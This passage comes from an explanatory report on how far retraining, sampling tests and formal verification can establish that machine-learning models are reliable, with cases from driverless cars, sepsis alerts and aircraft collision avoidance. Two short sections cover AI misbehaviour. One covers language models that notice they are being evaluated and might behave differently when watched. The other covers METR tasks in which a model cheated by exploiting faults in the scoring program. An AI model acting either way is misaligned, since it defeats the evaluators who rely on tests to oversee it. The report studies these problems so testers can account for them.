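The variation seems to depend less on the kind of behaviour than on how tightly training constrains it. In a further experiment, the team trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to use it. After retraining, how often the models used it ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after retraining.

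It isn't clear how common this is in commercial systems. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters also varied in how often they acknowledged failure, but they varied more in how well they solved puzzles too, so they are weaker examples of equally capable models behaving differently. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread.

### Turning retraining into evidence

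A developer can turn these experiments into a procedure that a buyer could check:

1. Write a stress test for each requirement that ordinary held-out data may not cover, and set the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Retrain with several seeds, starting from the earliest stage that the budget allows, and confirm that the models have similar held-out scores.
3. Run every stress test on every model. Report the lowest and highest scores as well as the average, and how much of the spread could come from the limited size of the test set.
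4. State which model will go into use and why.

Suppose the wheel firm corrects its labels, removes the chalk, and trains ten networks that all score 98% on ordinary photographs. Their scores on photographs of wet wheels range from 74% to 95%, and three networks meet the contract's requirement of 90%. The firm chooses the best one and tests it again on new wet photographs, because the highest of ten scores is probably partly due to luck.

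If the checkpoint passes again, the railway has good evidence about it, and the seven failures count only against the training procedure. If the firm retrains the same way next year, the new network may well fail, so the railway should ask for the full set of stress tests after every update. D'Amour and colleagues similarly treat a stress-test result as applying to one checkpoint, not to an architecture or a learning algorithm.

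Claims that one product is better than another also need to account for variation between training seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT that differed only in seed, and their scores on a test of social stereotypes covered a wider range than those of the top six models on the public leaderboard. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging comparisons to estimate how much more evidence a developer needs to account for this variation.

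A narrow spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten networks could rely on the same shortcut, or there could be a very different model that fits equally well but that none of the seeds produced.

### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

Training a model with ten different seeds costs about ten times as much as training it once. That is affordable for a small medical classifier, but a developer that can afford to train its largest model only once cannot report how much results vary between seeds. The PolyPythias models have at most 410 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading commercial models.

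Repeating only the last stage of training takes less computation, but it can miss some of the variation between models. The 100 models in the BERT experiment came from five runs of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, each followed by 20 short runs on a specific task. On the pronoun test, models from the same pretraining run tended to show similar reliance on gender, so a developer who repeated only the short stage would have underestimated how much that reliance varied. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Repeating the removal step with many seeds does not make up for using too few seeds in the original training.

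A developer can also save the full state of a run partway through and continue it several times. Feng and colleagues did this from halfway through reinforcement learning. In the most variable of eight tests, ten continuations ended with acknowledgement rates from 11% to 88%. The typical spread was much smaller, with a median standard deviation of ten percentage points. This method can reveal a problem with less compute than repeating the full run, but it misses differences that arise in the first half. Retraining a small version of the model takes even less compute, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that sensitivity to the seed changes with size, so the result may not hold for the full-size model.

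An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Developers still have to train every model, but they use all of them, and disagreement between the models can indicate that an input is unusual. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging good and bad models may do worse on a stress test than carefully choosing one of them.

Reducing the spread may be a better use of the money. A developer can reward the required behaviour directly if a program can score it and the model still sometimes produces it. Feng and colleagues instead added a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts. At 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the standard deviation of the acknowledgement rate from 19 points to 9, but the models solved fewer puzzles. At 7 billion, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9 and the models solved slightly more puzzles.

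### Arbitrary decisions and the freedom to choose

Multiplicity is harder to accept when the predictions are about people. If one model predicts that a defendant will be rearrested and an equally accurate one predicts that he won't, nothing about the defendant explains why the court received the first prediction. Any explanation of that prediction is also suspect, because the opposite prediction would come with its own explanation. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest its predictions. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In the study's data on violent rearrest, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

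The usual reply is that multiplicity lets developers choose a better model without losing accuracy, and there is good evidence for this in particular cases. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, its ordinary test score did not change. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival, and made their model follow patterns that clinicians expected, again without losing performance. A developer could choose a fairer model, or one with fewer inputs, in the same way.

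This reply justifies the choice of model better than it justifies each decision the model makes. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues tried to choose between models by minimising the difference in accuracy between racial groups, and still found 102 competing models that were nearly as good on that measure too. Choosing a model for a stated reason is much better than leaving the choice to the random seed, but some people's results will still depend on a choice that no stated reason settles.

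For those people, the developer could withhold the prediction and leave the decision to a human. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends ambiguity to risk scores by counting the people whose score changes by more than a set amount. It notes that ambiguity would then be the share of cases withheld. With the 44% ambiguity in the COMPAS data, the judge would have to decide nearly half the cases without a prediction, and the court might reasonably question whether the tool was worth having.

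## What testing on samples can show

Once a developer has chosen a checkpoint, the most direct evidence about it comes from running it on cases with known right answers and counting the mistakes. The calculation does not depend on the model's internals, so it works equally well for models of any size. The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases there are and how closely they resemble the cases the model will be used on. A formula gives the number of cases needed, but it is much harder to establish that they resemble those in actual use.

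### Tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases to make this chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below p, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent tests without a failure. This is roughly 3/p when p is small, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the exact figure is 2,995 tests. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,740 in total to make the same claim.

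95% confidence means that a model with a failure rate of p or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's failure rate is below p, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

A few thousand tests are manageable for many products, but some safety requirements call for far more. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing is impractical. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running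 at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways of saving time. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a trend to these figures and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, because testing it would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than the system does.

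Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, for which engineers could also review the code. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Reliability is even harder to assess for a neural network, because engineers cannot rely on code review and have only testing.

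Random tests can also miss rare inputs that an attacker could find. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce an image in which a single green pixel causes a model to classify a red traffic light as green. A random sample of dashboard photographs is very unlikely to include such an image. Only a proof that covers every input in a region can exclude such cases.

### Evidence from driving

Driverless cars are a well-known example of a machine-learning system with a very low target failure rate. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far they would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. In 2013, driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

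| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

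A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They also noted that the benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, changes over time. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

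These figures assume that the tester starts with no relevant knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much earlier evidence could help. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple safety monitor that can stop the car and that they can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues assign the remaining 10% of the probability to the worst case, which for a record without deaths is a car only just more dangerous than a human driver.

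The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, because it is a little more likely with a safe car than with a dangerous one, and 69 million such miles are enough. If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, the odds must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The standard calculation, shown in the table, requires only 275 million.

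This is a good reply to Kalra and Paddock if the prior confidence is sound, but the argument then depends mostly on the evidence for the safety monitor. The method is also demanding once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the rate is 20% below the human rate would take about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under the standard method.

Changing the software weakens the evidence too. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the engineers need another 19 million miles if they are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that every software version needs some testing on the road. This seems right for a learned component, since retraining with a different random seed can change behaviour that ordinary scores don't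 measure.

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nearly reached the first distance in the table. It reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore give slightly less than 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

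The evidence is much stronger for more common events. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. If the estimate for human drivers is right, luck alone can't plausibly explain the difference, and a simple calculation gives 95% confidence that the reduction is at least 86%. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes that caused any injury, a reduction of 82%.

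The benchmark is the weaker part of this comparison. A fair comparison requires the cars and the human drivers to face similar roads and traffic, and many of people's minor crashes go unreported. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results provide little evidence about country roads. An average can also hide differences between cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million of the driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin.

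Most of this evidence also comes from cars in public service, after regulators and the company had decided that they could operate. It can justify keeping those cars on the road, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a new driverless car would have to rely mainly on other evidence.

### Measuring an error rate

Most models make mistakes often enough for a tester to estimate the rate directly. Suppose the tester has n independent cases that played no part in development, and the model gets a share ê of them wrong. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most:

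ê + √(ln(20) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, the second term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. A model that gets 2% of them wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 3.2%. This margin is wide because it has to hold for any error rate. An exact calculation for 200 errors in 10,000 cases gives a limit of about 2.25%. Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula contains nothing about the model's size, its parameters or how close training came to the lowest loss. It does require that the tester fixed the model before seeing the test results. If the developer tests m models on the same cases and keeps the best, the margin has to allow for the luck of the winner:

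√((ln(m) + ln(20)) / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, choosing among 20 models raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and choosing among a million raises it to 2.9. So choosing among a modest number of models does little harm, as long as the tester accounts for that number when calculating the margin.

Generalisation bounds are meant to give a similar limit from the training data, without using held-out data. Like the mismatch in the inequality for task risk, such a bound has to cover every model that training could have returned. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million forms. With 200,000 training examples, the formula gives a worthless margin of about 740 percentage points.

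Better bounds use the fact that training tends to find fairly simple models. If the developer can compress the trained network to 10,000 bits, using a coding scheme chosen before training, the margin in the same example falls to about 13 points. This margin is informative, and such bounds help to explain why large networks work on new data. But the firm in the wheel example could set aside 20,000 photographs and get a margin of 0.9 points without relying on the model being simple. For a buyer, a generalisation bound is probably useful only when labelled data are so scarce that the developer can't hold any back.

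### Answers that come with a guarantee

A doctor can't tell from a model's overall error rate which individual predictions to doubt. Conformal prediction turns the model's single answer into a set of answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose a model gives each of five diagnoses a probability, and a hospital has 999 new cases with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital scores each case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. It then sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest. If this is 0.83, the hospital lists for each future patient every diagnosis that would score 0.83 or less, which means a probability of at least 17%.

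If the next patient comes from the same source as the 999, her score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 950, in which case her list contains the right diagnosis. This guarantee holds however the model works, even if its probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces long lists.

The 95% is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration cases, the long-run rate for a particular hospital will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Differences between patients are more serious, because the average is still 95% if the lists are right for 59% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 99% of everyone else. The hospital can calibrate separately for each group, but it then needs enough confirmed cases in each one.

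The guarantee also doesn't cover short lists on their own. A doctor may take a list with only one diagnosis as 95% certain, although the errors could be concentrated in those lists. The guarantee assumes that the next patient resembles the calibration patients, so it can fail if the population, the equipment or the model changes.

### Test data that are no longer fresh

Developers usually test a model more than once, changing it in response to each score, so the test data gradually become part of the training process. Even if each result shows only whether a change helped, 100 rounds can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of results. With m = 2¹⁰⁰, the guaranteed margin for 10,000 cases rises from 1.2 to about 6 percentage points. Reusing the data often distorts the score by less than this, but the original margin no longer applies.

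Yeganegi and colleagues simulated a severe case of choosing a policy and testing it on the same sample. Before relying on a randomised policy for building rival models, an auditor runs it on a sample of checkpoints with known gaps and calculates how often it is likely to miss a gap. The calculation should be right at least 95% of the time. It was right in 95.3% of trials when the auditor fixed one policy in advance, but in only 40.5% when the auditor tried 20 policies on the same sample and kept the one that looked best.

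The drop is expected, because if each of 20 independent policies has a 4.7% chance of looking better than it is, the chance that none of them does is only 38%. The standard remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 policies, allowing each 0.25%. In the simulation, this raised the figure to 98.1%. Yeganegi and colleagues designed the simulation to be as unfavourable as possible, so reuse will normally cause a smaller drop. But an auditor can apply the correction only if the developer reports every attempt, including failed ones.

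Contamination is a further problem in testing language models. Developers train them on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little sign of a drop. A high score on an old public test may therefore be genuine, but an outsider can't tell without new questions. Private tests avoid the problem only until someone runs them through a service that keeps the inputs for training.

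### When use differs from the test

All of these calculations treat the test cases as a random sample of future use. They account for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences between the test conditions and the conditions of use. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate in the conditions tested, and a tenth of the cases in use come from other conditions. If the model fails on all of those, its error rate in use is 11.8%. A larger sample from the tested conditions would estimate the 2% more precisely but would not reveal the other failures.

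The best-known example in medicine is a model that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

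The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. In Michigan, the value was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged, and only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics.

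Sampling error in the Michigan study was about one hundredth, too small to explain a difference of at least thirteen hundredths from the developer's figures. Different patients and different years may explain part of the difference. Another part probably comes from how each study defined sepsis and decided when it began, so the studies would disagree about the right answers even for identical patients. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so using a simple formula instead of a deep network does not protect against this kind of failure.

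A hospital can reduce the risk by testing a model on its own records before using it. Michigan's researchers ran such a test, but after their model was in service. The results apply only to that hospital and period. The hospital therefore has to monitor the model in use to detect later changes, and with a condition as serious as sepsis, some patients may be harmed before it detects them.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

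Unlike a photograph classifier, a large language model might behave differently when it is being tested, because the wording or setting of a task can show that it is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human participants. Much stronger models have appeared since.

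The study measured whether a model can detect a test, not whether it acts differently when it does. But acting differently could greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests that it detects, and it detects 90% of them. Of 2,995 tests without a failure, only about 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Those 300 support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, rather than below 0.1%. If the model detects every test, no number of tests can support a claim about behaviour that depends on being observed.

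Because a model might behave differently when it notices a test, testers can make their tests more realistic or replay tasks from actual use. Both help, but realism is difficult to measure, and a tester who relies on the model's own statements about whether it noticed the test has to assume that those statements are complete. This problem matters most for claims that a model won't do something harmful. It matters less for claims about accuracy, such as whether a model can solve a type of equation, because a model can't display an ability it doesn't have.

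### What counts as a success

Every error rate depends on a rule for marking the answers, and the choice of rule can matter more than the sample size. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

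Cheating here means getting the marks without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Cheated attempts can reasonably be counted in more than one way. If a customer wants to know how much finished work to expect, a cheated task is a failure. If a regulator wants to know what the model is capable of, counting it as a failure may understate the model's capability, because the model might have completed the task as intended if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out cheated attempts would bias the sample if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks.

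More testing under a single marking rule would reduce the sampling error in that rule's figure, but the figures would still differ by a factor of more than twenty. Testers should therefore fix the marking rule before the test and publish enough individual attempts for others to apply a different one.

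## What mathematical proof can show

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that testers would not think to try. Formal verification is the search for such proofs. It starts from a query, which consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property the output should have for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that violates the property), or runs out of time.

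### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is never negative.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. This puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. For y to reach −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1, but h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1.

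This approach is known as bound propagation, and better versions of it keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, h₁ simply equals x₁ + x₂. The other unit has a bend at zero, but over this range h₂ never rises above the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is never below −0.5, which is an improvement on −1 but still not enough.

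The remaining slack comes from the bend, so the next step is to split the query there. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y can't be negative, and every input falls into one of them, so the property holds for all inputs.

Modern verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the query, split it into cases if the bounds are too loose to prove the property, and repeat the process on each case.

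The example needed only one split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ has the same formula for every input in the set. A network with n units that can switch on or off has up to 2ⁿ cases, about a billion for 30 units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) traces this growth to the activation functions, since the rest of the network is linear and standard solvers handle it easily.

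Good bounds usually settle most cases early, but no known method avoids the growth for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large class of problems with no known algorithm that is always fast. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes some test networks that help to show why. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the first output reaches 1 only if a given logical formula is true. Proving that it never reaches 1 amounts to proving that no combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can do this.

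### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small ReLU networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network has five inputs, which describe the relative position, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advice, such as a strong left turn or no turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

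Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Their solver, Reluplex, handles the linear parts of the network first and splits a ReLU unit into cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that this often lets the solver ignore many of the units. Reluplex could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

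Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. (Not every failure is dangerous, because some properties concern distant aircraft that pose no threat.)

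Even the 139 proofs don't show that aircraft using these networks would avoid each other. Each proof covers a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of them. When the aircraft turns, its new position changes the network's inputs and therefore the next piece of advice. A network could satisfy every property and still alternate between advising left and right turns until it was too late to avoid a collision. The proofs also leave out errors in the position readings, the delay before the aircraft turns, and what the other aircraft does.

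An open-loop proof covers the network alone, while a closed-loop proof also covers the system the network controls. Closed-loop proofs exist for simpler systems. One method looks for a region of safe states from which the controller's next step always keeps the system in the region. A system that starts there stays safe forever, even though the verifier checked only one step.

The 2025 competition included 12 queries of this kind about control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best tool proved six and refuted six. The method needs a formula for how the system moves. In a related benchmark on drone stability, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics replaces that formula. The proof therefore applies only to the approximated dynamics, and someone has to show separately that the real drone behaves closely enough like them.

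### How far verifiers can reach

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. There were 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related queries, and 9 extended ones that fewer teams had voted for. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would break even only if about 94% of the guesses were right.

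The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results for 13 ranked tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The same tool won again, answering 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the small drop doesn't mean the tool got worse.

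These percentages depend heavily on which queries the organisers included. In both years, 1,080 of them concerned networks with only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner answered every one. Its results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks show a much wider range:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
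| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

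A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and when few pixels can change, few units can switch on or off. The traffic-sign networks are roughly a hundred times smaller, but they use step functions, which are hard to bound, and no tool proved any property of them. Anyone can check the 36 counterexamples by running the network. They are useful evidence of a weakness that test accuracy didn't reveal, since two of the three networks had classified more than 95% of German test images correctly.

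Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. On one benchmark, CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, good ordinary networks are well over 90% accurate. A network trained for provability classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still give the correct answer if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For another network, trained for changes four times as large, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

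Retraining invalidates a proof, but for a small network the developer can usually run the same queries again within hours.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if it never "proves" a false statement. In the 2025 competition, the organisers counted 62 regular-track answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When they also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property, the count rose to 495. Most of the errors in both counts came from SobolBox, which samples inputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

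But other tools had problems too. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, a tool called NNV received credit for 190 proofs under the strict rule and took first place. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to zero. (NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain this.)

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consisted of 50 queries that all had hidden counterexamples. Under the strict rule, NeuralSAT still received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, their totals of wrong answers rose by 12 and 18, respectively.

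Rounding is one reason such a small tolerance can matter. Many verifiers model the network using exact arithmetic, but the computer running it stores only a limited number of digits. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, because the numbers the computer can store at that size are 8 apart. A network that adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it should return 1 for an input of 1, but the computer returns 0. A proof that the output is above 0.5 for that input would be mathematically correct but would not hold for the running system.

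The result can also depend on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples. A tool no longer lost points for a counterexample that failed by less than one ten-thousandth, but that counterexample couldn't be used against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because no rule of this kind can settle a borderline case for every computer.

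A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which only loosens the bounds. This doesn't protect against bugs. In a 2026 competition, a tool called Agate gave 955 incorrect answers, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Seven other tools gave 180 incorrect answers between them, and one of those answers came from the winner.

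False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network once. If a tool reports a proof, the organisers normally learn that it is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. To fix this, the verifier can produce a proof that a separate program can check. For the network worked out by hand, the proof would list the two cases, give a short calculation for each, and confirm that the cases cover every input. For a large query, the list could have millions of entries, but the checker would need only simple arithmetic and could be small enough for people to review.

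VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organisers want to eventually. The need for them may be growing. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, gave no incorrect answers, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Even so, a buyer who doesn't trust one opaque AI system may not want to rely on a verifier written by another unless something simpler can check the results.

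### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, so splitting a unit into two cases doesn't make the formulas linear.

The transformers in the table are image classifiers with two or three layers and only about 60% accuracy. The team that proposed the benchmark simplified them to make verification feasible, and removed queries that were very easy or for which a search had found a counterexample. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 queries in 2025 and 123 in 2026, with a limit of 100 seconds per query.

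In 2026, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. If sound, these proofs would be a major advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Queries with known counterexamples had also been removed from this benchmark, leaving few that could expose a false proof, a weakness Kaulen and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier. Until someone checks ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

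A separate benchmark, which includes transformers that generate images, has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger than the largest image classifier in the transformer benchmark. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, it also has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten pieces. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on verifying large GPT models, but no competition result shows that anyone can verify a commercial one.

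### Guarantees with a probability attached

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's size. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and uses the most common answer. Two very similar images produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so the most common answer is unlikely to differ between them.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change to the image this can rule out. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than:

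σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is defined so that a share p of the values in a normal distribution lie below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies. A sampling bound then gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, so the answer holds for any change smaller than 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. The tester generates the noise, so the samples come from exactly the distribution the bound assumes, which is rarely true of test cases collected from the world.

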